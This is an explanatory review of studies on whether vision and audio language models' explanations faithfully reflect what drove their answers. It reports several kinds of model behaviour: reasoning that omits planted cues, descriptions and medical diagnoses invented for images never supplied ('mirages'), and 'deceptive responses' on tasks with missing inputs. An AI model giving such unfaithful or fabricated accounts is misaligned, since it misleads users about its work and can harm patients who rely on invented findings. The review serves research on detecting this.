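*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) used 100 questions about depth in photographs. Each photograph has a red box around one object and a blue box around another, and the model must decide which object is closer to the camera. The researchers made two versions of every question, one with a cue pointing to the right answer and one with the same kind of cue pointing to the wrong one.

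Some cues were in the text: a hint such as "According to me, the answer is (A)", asterisks around an option, or the order of the options. Others were in the image: a hint written on the photograph, a thicker outline around one box, or a layout with left and right swapped. The effect of a cue is the accuracy gap:

accuracy gap = accuracy when the cue is right − accuracy when the cue is wrong

If a model answers 80 questions correctly with helpful cues and 50 with misleading ones, the gap is 30 points. Balasubramanian and colleagues examined the reasoning only where the gap was statistically significant, and only for pairs in which the model was right with the helpful cue and wrong with the misleading one. GPT-4.1 then sorted each chain of thought by whether it relied on the cue, mentioned but discarded it, or never mentioned it. Only reasoning that relied on the cue counted as faithful.

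In a few of these pairs, the answer will have changed by chance. In the example, 35 answers might have changed toward the hint and 5 away from it, so perhaps 5 of the 35 changes had nothing to do with the hint. A faithful explanation of those five would not mention the hint.

But accidents cannot explain the main result. Models not trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that meet a goal such as a correct answer, almost never acknowledged the cues, no matter how large the gap was. This group included Llama 3.2 Vision and several sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL. QVQ, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the researchers class as trained by reinforcement learning, acknowledged the cues far more often and had smaller gaps.

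The training method may not be the cause, since the two groups also differ in size and developer. The classification is also questionable, because the group without reinforcement learning includes VLM-R1, whose developers call it "R1-style" after DeepSeek-R1, a model known for being trained with reinforcement learning.

Even the models in the reinforcement-learning group acknowledged visual cues less often than textual ones. They mentioned explicit hints most often and hardly ever mentioned the thickness of a box or the left-right layout. Some of the closed models' omissions may result from how their reasoning was obtained, since OpenAI supplies only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning and the researchers had to prompt Gemini to write its reasoning into the reply.

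Misleading cues also sometimes led a model to reason toward one answer and then give another. For example, one model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Such reversals could warn a reader that something unmentioned had affected the answer, but they were less common with visual cues.

### Cues that seem reasonable to mention

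Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models mention a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. Their evidence comes from two sets of photographs with cues that nobody planted. In Waterbirds, the model decides whether a bird is a water bird or a land bird, and the background is sometimes misleading. All 12 models, including some that almost never acknowledged a planted cue, cited the background in 41 to 94% of cases. In CelebA, the model decides whether a celebrity has blond hair, and the possible cue is gender. The models cited gender as a reason in at most 1% of cases.

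The Waterbirds result shows that these models can cite a visual cue in their reasoning. The contrast with CelebA is less convincing, because the two cues differed greatly in strength. A matching background raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 34% to 93%, while gender made a difference of at most 10 points for any model. The CelebA photographs don't come in pairs, so the researchers could not pick out the answers that gender had changed. Most of the hair-color answers probably did not depend on gender, in which case it was correct to leave it out of the explanations.

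### A heart that changes a program

*When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) argues that questions with a correct answer make it impossible to separate a difficult task from unfaithful reasoning. In *A Heart Means Recursion*, Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using a task with two correct solutions. They asked models to write a short program that visits every item in a branching data structure. The program can use recursion, where a function calls itself, or iteration, which uses a loop.

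The prompt included a picture of a simple colored symbol and told the model to choose a strategy while looking at it. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 never chose recursion without a picture, but chose it every time when shown a red heart. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose recursion 40% of the time without a picture. Random noise and photographs of animals had almost no such effect.

The researchers tested 288 symbols and counted a symbol as effective if it changed the rate of recursion by at least 10 percentage points. They then used keyword rules to sort the models' thinking traces, the reasoning that the developer makes available. Claude returned no traces. The table shows the results for the other two:

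| Model | Trace | Effective symbols | Ineffective symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Credits the symbol | 25.0% | 19.3% |
| | Dismisses the symbol | 71.5% | 77.9% |
| | Does not mention it | 3.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Credits the symbol | 50.4% | 74.7% |
| | Dismisses the symbol | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| | Does not mention it | 32.7% | 9.6% |

The figure Tartaglini and colleagues emphasize, the 71.5% they count as unfaithful, is too high. A symbol that raises the rate of recursion from 40% to 60% changes only about one answer in five, so dismissing the symbol may be correct in the traces behind the other four. The threshold is also so low that, with 20 programs per symbol and a baseline of 40%, roughly half of the symbols with no real effect would cross it by chance.

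Comparing the two columns is more informative. If the traces reflected the symbols' influence, they should credit symbols that changed the answer much more often than symbols that didn't. Gemini's traces did so only slightly more often, though chance errors in the classification would shrink any difference. GPT-5.4's traces credited symbols more often when the symbols didn't change the answer. In one such trace, GPT-5.4 interpreted a pink X as ruling out recursion and chose iteration, which it also chose without a picture. The X may still have influenced the choice, since two reasons can favor the same option.

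The instruction to look at the picture probably encouraged such claims. When the researchers included a symbol without referring to it, some symbols still had large effects, up to a 50-point increase in recursion for GPT-5.4. In this setup, its traces never mentioned the picture.

### Editing what an explanation cites

A planted cue can reveal that an explanation left something out. It says little about whether the features that the explanation does cite played any part. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, developed a test for that, with four steps:

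1. Ask the model a question about a picture, then ask for the reasons behind its answer.
2. Have a language model extract the visual features that the explanation cites.
3. Have an image editor change one of those features and leave the rest of the picture alone.
4. Ask the same question about the edited picture, and have a language model judge whether the new answer and the new explanation fit the change.

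Each edit scores 1 if both the answer and the explanation pass, and 0 otherwise. On 120 examples built from questions about everyday photographs, average scores ranged from 0.435 for Llama 3.2 Vision to 0.674 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Scores depended heavily on the judge, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to 0.555 when Qwen3-235B replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro in extracting the features and judging the results.

Under the 2025 version, changing a feature cited as decisive must change the output in a predictable way. This is difficult to apply to an example in the researchers' own prompt, in which a model says that a person is a firefighter because he wears full protective gear and holds a fire hose. The suggested edit replaces the hose with a cello and the man with a woman. Someone in full protective gear is probably still a firefighter, even with a cello, so giving the same answer is not an error.

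In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) edit the visual evidence a model cites, then check whether its answer and explanation change. In their main example, a model identifies a racket and cites its strings. After the strings are replaced with a solid surface like that of a paddle, the model gives the same answer and cites the strings again, so it fails both checks.

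But suppose a model identifies a car by its headlights, tires and windshield, and the editor removes the headlights. The tires and windshield are still enough to show that it is a car, so the model may keep its answer as long as its new explanation no longer cites the headlights.

The 2026 version also checks the edits. Software marks the region that should change and rejects the edit if too little has changed inside it or too much outside. The benchmark grew to 300 picture-question pairs, including driving scenes and questions about spatial layout. Two people also judged a sample of 100 results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They agreed on 88, and the automatic score matched their verdict on 83 of those.

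The six models scored between 0.44 and 0.60. After the first edit, the answer was consistent with the new picture in 58 to 71% of cases and the explanation in 46 to 62%. Some models therefore updated the answer while still citing a feature that was no longer in the picture.

### What a pass or a failure means

The corrected rule is fairer, but it passes some unfaithful explanations. In the repaired mug example, the dull band decided the answer, but the explanation cited the chip in the rim. If an editor removes the chip, the model will still answer "repaired" because of the band, and its new explanation might cite a faint line near the handle. The line supports the answer, so the judge could reasonably pass both explanations and miss that the first was unfaithful. The 2025 rule would have failed the first explanation, but it would also have failed the model that recognized a car without its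 headlights.

Ding and colleagues say that a pass means only that the test found no inconsistency, not that the explanation reflects the model's internal process. A failure is easier to interpret, but it can also have more than one cause. The model that still cites strings on a solid racket may have misperceived the edited picture, in which case its explanation of the original picture could have been faithful.

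Training a model to write better explanations may not help it pass tests of this kind. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), training four small models on written rationales raised the average score for how well their explanations were grounded in the image from 61.5% to 79.3%. But the sensitivity of their decisions to changes in the relevant visual evidence, which the explanations cited, fell from 75.1% to 65.7%.

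### Shapley values

Attribution methods assign a weight to each part of the input instead of testing one chosen feature. A common choice is the Shapley value, which is used in game theory to divide a payoff fairly among cooperating players. Here the players are parts of the input, and the payoff is the probability that the model gives its answer.

Suppose there are only two parts, an image and a question, and that the probability of the answer is:

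- 0.1 with neither
- 0.2 with the image alone
- 0.6 with the question alone
- 0.9 with both

The image's contribution depends on when it arrives. If it comes first, it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.2. If it comes after the question, it raises it from 0.6 to 0.9. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

image: ½ · (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.2

question: ½ · (0.5 + 0.7) = 0.6

The values add up to 0.8, which is the whole increase from 0.1 to 0.9. The question accounts for 75% of that increase and the image for 25%.

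Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, applied this to four models with 7 billion parameters, released between October 2023 and August 2024. They treated every image patch and text token as a separate part and estimated its value for each token the model generated. After scaling and averaging the values over the whole output, they calculated the text's share:

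text share = Σ_text |φⱼ| / Σ_all |φⱼ|

where φⱼ is the averaged value of part *j*. For answers to questions about photographs, the text's share was between 85 and 97%. When the models wrote explanations, it fell by 1 to 30 percentage points across the tasks, and it fell further for chains of thought than for post hoc explanations. The picture thus had more influence on the stated reasons than on the answers.

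Parcalabescu and Frank ask why a model would use the image to explain a decision that relied little on it. The figures do not establish that this happens, though it would be a serious failing if it did. Hiding a question makes almost any answer unlikely, so the text gets a large share of the measured influence even when the picture determines the answer. An explanation also has to name things in the picture, and each of those words depends on the image, while a one-word answer may depend on a single small patch. Even a faithful explanation would therefore tend to give the image more weight than the answer did.

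Their other measure, CC-SHAP, partly avoids this by comparing how the weight is spread over individual patches and words for the answer and for the explanation. It is 1 if the two spreads are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. On multiple-choice questions about captions, it was generally negative for three of the models and positive for mPLUG-Owl3, the newest. But nobody knows what score a perfectly faithful explanation would get, and Parcalabescu and Frank describe CC-SHAP as a measure of self-consistency.

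One advantage of CC-SHAP over tests that edit the input is that nobody has to decide whether an answer has changed. In one such test, inserting "trial and error" into the prompt changed a model's answer about a horse's location from "on the sidewalk" to "city intersection", but both could describe the same place.

### Where an audio model finds its evidence

Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, used Shapley values to find which moments of a recording affected an audio language model's answer. They built ten-second scenes from separate sounds, so they knew exactly when each one occurred. They then asked the model yes-or-no questions, such as whether a dog barked before a door slammed. To calculate the Shapley values, they divided each recording into half-second windows, silenced different combinations of them, and measured how the model's preference between "yes" and "no" changed.

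If the relevant sounds take up 10% of the recording but receive 30% of the weight, their density is 3. Morais and colleagues call an answer grounded when the density is above 1. In five models, including Audio Flamingo Next and Qwen3-Omni, 67 to 73% of the wrong answers were grounded. The researchers conclude that models usually find the relevant sound and then misinterpret it.

Random weights would also meet the threshold for being grounded fairly often, so the comparison between models is better evidence. Their accuracy ranged from 55.0 to 78.4%, while the share of weight on the relevant sounds stayed between 0.259 and 0.306. Differences in locating the evidence therefore cannot explain the differences in accuracy. When the researchers removed a sound, reversed the order of two, or otherwise altered a scene so that the correct answer changed, no model changed its answer accordingly in more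 than 45.9% of cases.

The models in the study were not asked for verbal explanations, but the results suggest that an explanation could be accurate but of little use. For example, "I based this on the bark and the slam" might correctly identify the sounds that affected the answer without revealing that the model had their order wrong.

### When either input would be enough

Many tests of attribution methods delete the parts of an image that the method highlighted and check whether the model's confidence falls. *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* (Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2026) points out that this fails when the model can answer from the text alone. In its example, the model is asked whether a picture contains a tennis racket, and a person has drawn a box around the racket. Deleting the boxed area hardly reduces the model's confidence, so the test gives a correctly placed box a poor score.

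Shapley values alone do not solve the problem. The table shows two extreme cases, with the probability of the answer for each combination of inputs:

| Case | Neither | Image only | Text only | Both | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either input is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | −1 |
| Both inputs are necessary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | +1 |

The Shapley values are identical, although the model works very differently in the two cases. The interaction distinguishes them:

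interaction = p(both) − p(image only) − p(text only) + p(neither)

Ky and colleagues ranked methods that highlight important parts of the input, first by deleting and restoring parts of the image and then by doing the same with the text. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.06, so a method's rank in one did not predict its rank in the other. Ky and colleagues propose instead scoring methods by the interaction between image and text. This is useful for testing whether a model combined the two, but it is a poor general measure of faithfulness. If a model answered from the text alone, the interaction is zero, so a method that correctly identified the text as the source would get no credit.

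The study concerns highlighted regions, but its argument also applies to explanations in words. Suppose a model's explanation mentions a racket in a photograph, and someone then edits the racket out. If the model's answer stays the same, it may never have used the racket, or it may have used both the racket and the wording of the question when either alone was enough.

### Why an omission is ambiguous

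When a thicker outline changes a model's answer but the explanation does not mention the outline, the encoder must have kept at least some information about it. The model may still lack access to that information when it writes the explanation, lack words for it, or leave it out. Even with access to the cue, a model could detect that one outline is thicker without having any information about the effect on its answer.

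A lack of vocabulary is the easiest cause to rule out, because "thick", "left" and "heart" are common words. Balasubramanian and colleagues put hints either in the question or on the photograph. Models acknowledged a hint less often when it was on the photograph, although the same words would describe it in both places. This result does not show whether the models had trouble reading the hint on the photograph or read it and didn't mention it.

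A tester can check whether a model has access to a cue by asking about it directly or, if the cue has no name, by asking the model to pick out a matching sample. Neither test shows whether the model can tell that the cue affected its answer.

Attention maps, which show the parts of an image from which a model drew information, are a weaker tool. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes a model that attended to two different food items but wrote that the pictures were identical, and presents this as proof that the model ignored what it had seen. The model may instead have processed both items and failed to compare them.

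The experiments with symbols offer better evidence about whether models can tell how a cue influences them. Tartaglini and colleagues asked the models whether each symbol suggested recursion or iteration. The replies correlated only weakly with the symbols' actual effects (0.22 to 0.31). Claude Opus 4.7 said that a plain triangle suggested iteration, although the triangle made it use recursion every time. The model could see and name the triangle, so neither perception nor vocabulary was the obstacle. The question was an imperfect test, however, because what a symbol suggests may differ from what the model expects itself to do.

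In another of their experiments, a model had to choose a symbol that would make a second copy of itself use recursion, and it could try again after seeing the result. If it could identify the symbols that had this effect but left them out of its explanations, it should have chosen them here. Claude tended to choose spirals, infinity signs and arrows instead of the hearts and triangles that worked best on it, and needed 5.2 attempts on average. GPT-5.4 needed 14. For these two models, a lack of access to this information is the more likely explanation. The case is weaker for Gemini, which needed only 1.3 attempts.

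The researchers also replaced each picture with a caption, such as "an image of a yellow heart", repeated until it took up as many tokens as the picture. The captions' effects had little relation to the pictures' effects, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.31, so the pictures' effects depended on something the captions did not convey. An explanation that cited the yellow heart would identify the right cue, but a reader could not use it to predict what a similar picture would do.

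Researchers could test whether a model omits a cue it could have reported by telling it to list everything that might have affected its answer and mark what actually did. A correct list would show that the earlier omission came from habit or from what the prompt had asked for. The test would need control cues that have no effect, because a model given this instruction might mark every cue it can find, much as GPT-5.4 cited symbols that had changed nothing.

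## Explanations of inputs that were missing or degraded

If a model receives no picture but writes an explanation that reads like the ones it writes about real pictures, the wording is not evidence that it used a picture. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, many models wrote such explanations, for both images and sound. These experiments provide less evidence about ordinary use, when the input is present.

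### What the wording can prove

Bayes' rule gives the weight of an explanation as evidence that the model used the image:

P(used | text) / P(unused | text) = [P(text | used) / P(text | unused)] × [P(used) / P(unused)]

Suppose a model writes "the lungs are clear" for 40% of chest X-rays, whether or not it uses the image. The first bracket is then 1, so the sentence doesn't change the odds that the model used the image. If the model wrote the sentence only 4% of the time without using the image, the sentence would multiply those odds by 10.

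More detail does not help a reader who cannot see the picture tell whether a description is accurate. A model might read a license plate correctly or invent one, and either way the reader gets a string of letters and digits that can only be verified against the photograph.

Removing the image gives a rough estimate of P(text | unused), the probability that the model would write the same text if it didn't use the image. The estimate is rough because a model that ignores an image may write differently from one that never received it.

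### Describing pictures that nobody supplied

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about pictures, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray showed, without attaching them. They call a response a mirage if it describes the absent picture without expressing doubt. In practice, they used GPT-5 to check the responses and counted every one that mentioned neither a missing image nor any uncertainty. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from the second half of 2025. On average, the models tested produced mirages more than 60% of the time.

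The models were given no images, but their answers were specific and would have seemed reasonable alongside a picture. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and cited its filtering structures, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle and cited branching fibers. Gemini 3 Pro gave an exact count of 98 people in a crowd.

The prompt had a large effect. When Asadi and colleagues told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most produced mirages 90 to 100% of the time. Responses from the same companies' chat applications mentioned the missing image more often than responses from the programming interfaces, but adding a line stating that there was one attachment largely removed the difference.

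That line also appeared in a test of invented diagnoses, in which researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to describe and diagnose each of five kinds of medical image. The model reported diseases more often than normal results overall, and its common diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Because the prompt falsely said that an image was attached, the test shows what the model invents when it assumes an image is present, but not how often it would do so after a failed upload.

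An omitted image is also an unusual input. A question about "this X-ray" presupposes an X-ray, and models have presumably had little training in responding that it is missing. A model could fail to detect that an image is missing and still use images properly when it receives them.

### High scores without the pictures

Asadi and colleagues also gave four models the questions from six benchmarks with the images or videos removed. On average, each model's accuracy without them was between 70 and 80% of its accuracy with them.

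Guessing inflates this ratio. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scores 80% with images and 50% by guessing without them would still keep 62.5% of its accuracy. The table uses the paper's counts for MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 medical questions with five options each. The last column subtracts the 20% expected from guessing before dividing.

| Model | With images | Without images | Share kept | Share kept above guessing |
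|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy with images and the lowest without them. Images added 39.9 points to its score, which contradicts the paper's statement that every model's text-only accuracy was larger than its gain from images.

Even so, all three models did much better than chance without the images, because the questions contain clues to the answers. Many medical questions include a patient's history, from which a doctor could also infer a likely diagnosis. Models may also have seen the questions in training. Adding a benchmark's name to the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which suggests the model had learned patterns specific to that benchmark.

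In the most extreme case, Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from the chest X-ray benchmark ReXVQA, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the larger multimodal models they tested and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. It had probably learned patterns in how the benchmark's questions and answers were written, which the radiologists had no chance to study, so we can infer little from the result about skill in reading X-rays.

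The model also wrote rationales, some of which the researchers describe as indistinguishable from the benchmark's own, though they report no test in which readers tried to tell the two apart. The model could not take in images, so every finding it cited came from the text. Some of those findings were presumably true of the X-ray, just as the mug really did have a chip in its rim.

To build fairer tests, the researchers removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without images. This removed about three-quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks. The filter is harsh, since three models guessing at random among five options would eliminate 49% of the questions.

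Scores on the remaining questions in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions, are good evidence that models use images. All three models had failed these 428 questions without the images. With the images, they answered 67 to 73% correctly, while guessing would get only about 25%. On the remaining questions in MicroVQA, which uses microscope images, they scored only 15 to 23%, about what guessing would achieve.

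For the questions that the filter removed, it is unclear whether the models also used the images when they had them.

### Why being told to guess lowers the score

GPT-5.1 answered questions with missing images more accurately when it wasn't told that the image was missing. In one condition, the researchers left out the image without comment. In the other, they told the model that the image had been removed and asked it to take its best guess from its knowledge and give its reason. Accuracy was lower in the second condition on all three benchmarks they tested. On MMMU-Pro, it was lower in 23 subjects, higher in 5 and the same in 2.

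Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model reasons cautiously from what the question states when told to guess, but also draws on patterns learned from similar questions when it proceeds as if there were an image. Describing an imagined picture could help it use those patterns. For example, if a question's wording usually goes with a particular kind of scan, describing that scan would lead the model to the usual answer.

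The paper does not examine the model's internal vectors, and acknowledges that its account of the mechanism is an inference. The instruction to guess told the model that the image was missing, but it also asked for a reason and told the model to rely on its knowledge. Either of these additions could have steered the model away from cues in the question's wording. Whatever the cause, benchmark designers who tell a model to guess in order to find questions it can answer without the image will probably miss some of them.

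### Training models to notice

Models differ so much in how often they invent content that the figures from late 2025 can't be applied to current ones. OpenAI tests its models on CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, with the charts removed. In the system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, the rate of deceptive responses was 87% for the earlier model o3 and 9% for GPT-5 with thinking. OpenAI had rewarded GPT-5 during training for admitting that it could not complete tasks with missing inputs.

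The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports 34% for GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.2, it reports 88.8% when the prompt imposed a strict output format, such as only an integer, and 54% when it didn't. The 54% figure is more relevant here because a bare integer contains no explanation, and it is still clearly worse than GPT-5.1's 34%.

In a larger test, Miah, Haque and colleagues (*Detect Before You Leap*, June 2026) also found high mirage rates, from 57.3 to 75.0%, in 14 vision-language models on 19,004 examples. They then used a separate CLIP encoder to check how well each image matched the question, and withheld answers when the match was poor. This cut the rate to 7.5%. Such a filter can catch a blank or unrelated image, but it doesn't examine the model that answers, so it cannot detect when that model ignores a relevant image.

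*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes training models on blank and wrong images as well as the right ones, so that they decline when the image does not support an answer. Across ten base models, the mirage rate on unsuitable images fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. The models stopped inventing answers about blank images, and the remaining failures involved wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. The models also sometimes declined when given the right image.

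### Signs of an ignored picture inside the model

A model that receives the right picture but writes about it without using it is more worrying. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the internal vectors of Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL.

Nobody can tell from a response alone whether the model ignored the image, so researchers tested this indirectly by asking each question with and without its image. They labeled the response given with the image "mirage-like" if both responses gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model had said it needed an image when none was provided.

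A probe could separate these two groups by topic instead of by use of the image. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times, then built pairs of responses that had the same image and nearly the same question but opposite labels. Linear probes trained on the layers' outputs for these pairs were 57.2 to 75.0% accurate, where guessing would score 50%. A simple classifier that used only the words of the responses scored between 45.5 and 66.7%. The probes were more accurate in every comparison, by 1 to 13 points.

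Another kind of probe, which received the difference between the model's vectors with and without the image, reached 97.4% accuracy. But the labels depend on how similar the two responses are, and the vectors include those for the responses' words, so the difference will tend to be small when the words are nearly the same. The high accuracy is therefore close to circular, and the lower figures are more informative.

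The labels are also uncertain. If a model gives the same answer with and without an image, it may have ignored the image, or the image may have confirmed what the text suggested. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe their labels as heuristic and their findings as correlational. The probes show that the vectors differ between the two groups, but a user cannot yet use them to tell whether the model ignored the image in a particular explanation.

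The researchers propose that mirages have two causes. A model may answer from associations in the text, or it may form an internal representation of a picture that isn't there and answer from that. To measure how much the text alone helps, they compare the probability of the correct answer *a*\* given the question *Q* with its probability given an uninformative prompt *Q*₀:

PHI = log p(a\* | Q) − log p(a\* | Q₀)

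Ovis averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the question's text made the correct answer about three times as likely (taking natural logarithms). It averaged −0.41 on VQA-RAD, a set of short questions about medical scans, so the text made the correct answer less likely there. The probes generally worked best on VQA-RAD, and the researchers suggest that mirages on that set come mostly from imagined pictures.

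This evidence is indirect, since nobody has shown that the models' vectors contain such a picture. If they do, an explanation could faithfully report what the answer was based on and still be false, because the model made up the picture.

### Do models know that a missing input mattered?

*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* tests more directly what models can report about missing evidence. It gives ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 from mid-2026, only part of an input, asks whether that part is sufficient, and checks their predictions of how they would answer if they also had the rest.

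In the film task, models chose genres from a plot summary and a poster. Two tasks presented the same mathematical problem as text and as a picture. In the driving task, models received images from three of a car's six cameras. The table gives medians. The last column, which covers only the eight open-weight models, shows how often the answer changed when the researchers added the request for a self-report without changing the input.

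| Task | Predicted a change | Changed with the full input | Changed with the prompt alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% | 59.8% |
| Odd and even functions | 0.0% | 7.4% | 4.2% |
| Maximum flow in a network | 0.0% | 34.4% | 17.4% |
| Driving questions | 1.8% | 28.7% | 19.0% |

Answers changed more often than the models predicted in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, and never changed in the other two. This doesn't always mean the models underestimated how much the missing input mattered. On the film task, adding or dropping a single genre counted as a change, and changing the prompt alone altered most answers. So a model could be right that it didn't need the poster and still list different genres without it.

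The gap remained when the researchers used the same type of prompt on both sides of the comparison. But they acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the missing evidence from the models' general sensitivity to any change in the input. Supplying the poster of a different film would be a useful control.

The wording of the prompt also affected the models' predictions. The standard prompt told models to repeat their answer if the missing input would add nothing. Removing this sentence for two models raised the median rate of predicted changes on the film task from 10.3% to 32.0%, still well below the actual rate of 68.8%.

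When models did say that their evidence was insufficient, they were usually right. On the film task, the answer then changed in a median of 77.6% of cases. But models had given this warning in only 13.9% of the cases where the answer changed, compared with 58.6% on the driving task.

The driving questions also gave the most encouraging result. People had marked which camera showed the evidence for each answer. When models had all six views and their self-reports implied that only one set of three was decisive, that set included the marked camera 97.3% of the time. There were only 55 questions, and a model can identify the right camera without having relied on it. Still, these explanations were specific to their inputs.

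### Noise, gaps and silence

Researchers can degrade audio gradually. In *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025) added noise to recordings or silenced parts of them, then compared the resulting chains of thought with those for the clean recordings. A language model scored each pair from 1 (contradictory) to 5 (identical in meaning). The table gives average scores for questions about animal sounds and for MMAU, a broader benchmark.

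| Change to the recording | Audio Flamingo 3, animals | Audio Flamingo 3, MMAU | Qwen2.5-Omni, animals | Qwen2.5-Omni, MMAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise (1/100 of the signal's power) | 4.41 | 4.44 | 4.58 | 4.33 |
| 20% silenced | 4.60 | 4.41 | 4.68 | 4.45 |
| Loud noise (100 times the signal's power) | 2.89 | 3.57 | 2.45 | 3.22 |
| Completely silent | 3.01 | 3.65 | 2.35 | 3.39 |

On MMAU, Audio Flamingo 3 scored less than a point lower with complete silence than with faint noise. Mousavi and colleagues report that Audio Flamingo 3 often described sounds that weren't there, while Qwen2.5-Omni frequently output that it could hear nothing. Qwen's scores for silent recordings were lower on most question sets, but slightly higher on questions about the speaker's gender (2.95 against 2.87).

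These scores are hard to interpret because the study doesn't report a baseline score for chains of thought about two unrelated recordings. Two chains of thought about the same question and answer options will share much of their content even if the recordings have nothing in common. If the baseline on MMAU were about 3.6, Audio Flamingo 3's reasoning there would contain almost nothing specific to the recording. If it were 2, much of what the model wrote about silence would match what it had written about the actual sound.

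Both models' accuracy held up until the noise was as strong as the signal or until more than 60% of the recording was silent. They may still have been using the sound, because an animal call or a speaker's voice may be recognizable from a short stretch.

Mousavi and colleagues also edited the model's reasoning before it answered, to test whether the reasoning affected the answer. Paraphrasing the reasoning hardly ever changed the answer, but cutting it short, adding mistakes or replacing it with meaningless filler often did. The answer therefore depended on the content of the reasoning, even though that content depended only loosely on the sound. If a model writes that it hears barking in a silent recording, that statement may lead it to answer "dog".

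In the final test, the researchers mixed in a voice that repeatedly spoke a wrong answer, no louder than the original recording. Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy on animal sounds fell from about 75% to about 25%. The model was using the recording in this case, but it relied on the spoken words more than the animal's sound, much as the models in the pain study recognized pain only when the speaker mentioned it.

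## What a reader can recover from the explanation

A reader may want to know what was in the picture or why the model answered as it did. Suppose a model writes 300 words about the repaired mug, covering its color, its shape, the chip in the rim and the dull band near the handle. A reader could answer almost any question about the mug from this description, but would not know that the band alone decided the model's answer. A reader given only "The glaze is duller near the handle, so it has been repaired" would learn that the band alone decided it, but not what color the mug is.

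Researchers can test for either kind of knowledge by giving a person or a second model only the text. They test how well the text describes the picture by asking this reader questions about the picture. They can also test how well the text explains the answer by asking the reader to predict what the first model will do. How well the reader can predict this is known as simulatability. Most tests with images ask about the picture.

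### Answering questions from a caption

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, ran an early version of this experiment with people. Participants answered questions about photographs given the question alone, the question with a one-sentence caption, or the question with the photograph. The last column of the table shows the gain from the caption divided by the gain from the photograph.

| Type of question | Question alone | With caption | With photograph | Share of the gain |
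|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 67.6% | 79.0% | 95.8% | 40% |
| Number | 25.8% | 39.7% | 83.4% | 24% |
| Other | 21.2% | 44.4% | 72.7% | 45% |

The shares are approximate because the caption results come from a smaller set of questions. Captions helped least with numbers, presumably because people rarely count things when they describe a scene.

The people who wrote these questions were told to stump a "smart robot", so everyday questions may be easier. According to *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind* (2020), human captions answered at least a third of the questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. Nearly half of such questions ask what something is or request a description. In a sample of yes-or-no questions, captions answered 22 of the 50 whose answer was yes but only 13 of the 50 whose answer was no, since people seldom mention what a picture doesn't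 contain.

*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to captions by 24 models. Each model described 657 images without access to the questions. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, then used each caption to answer about 50 multiple-choice questions about the image, or indicated that the caption didn't contain the answer. The researchers had already removed questions that Qwen2.5-72B could answer without a caption.

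The table shows how many points of accuracy were lost when the caption replaced the image:

| Model | Photographs | Documents | Product pages | Scenes for robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.0 | 10.1 | 5.0 | 15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.4 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 29.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 34.1 | 28.7 | 25.0 | 41.8 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 1.1 points apart when they answered questions from the images, but 17.2 points apart when the reader answered from their captions. How well a model answers questions about an image is therefore a poor guide to how much its description will convey.

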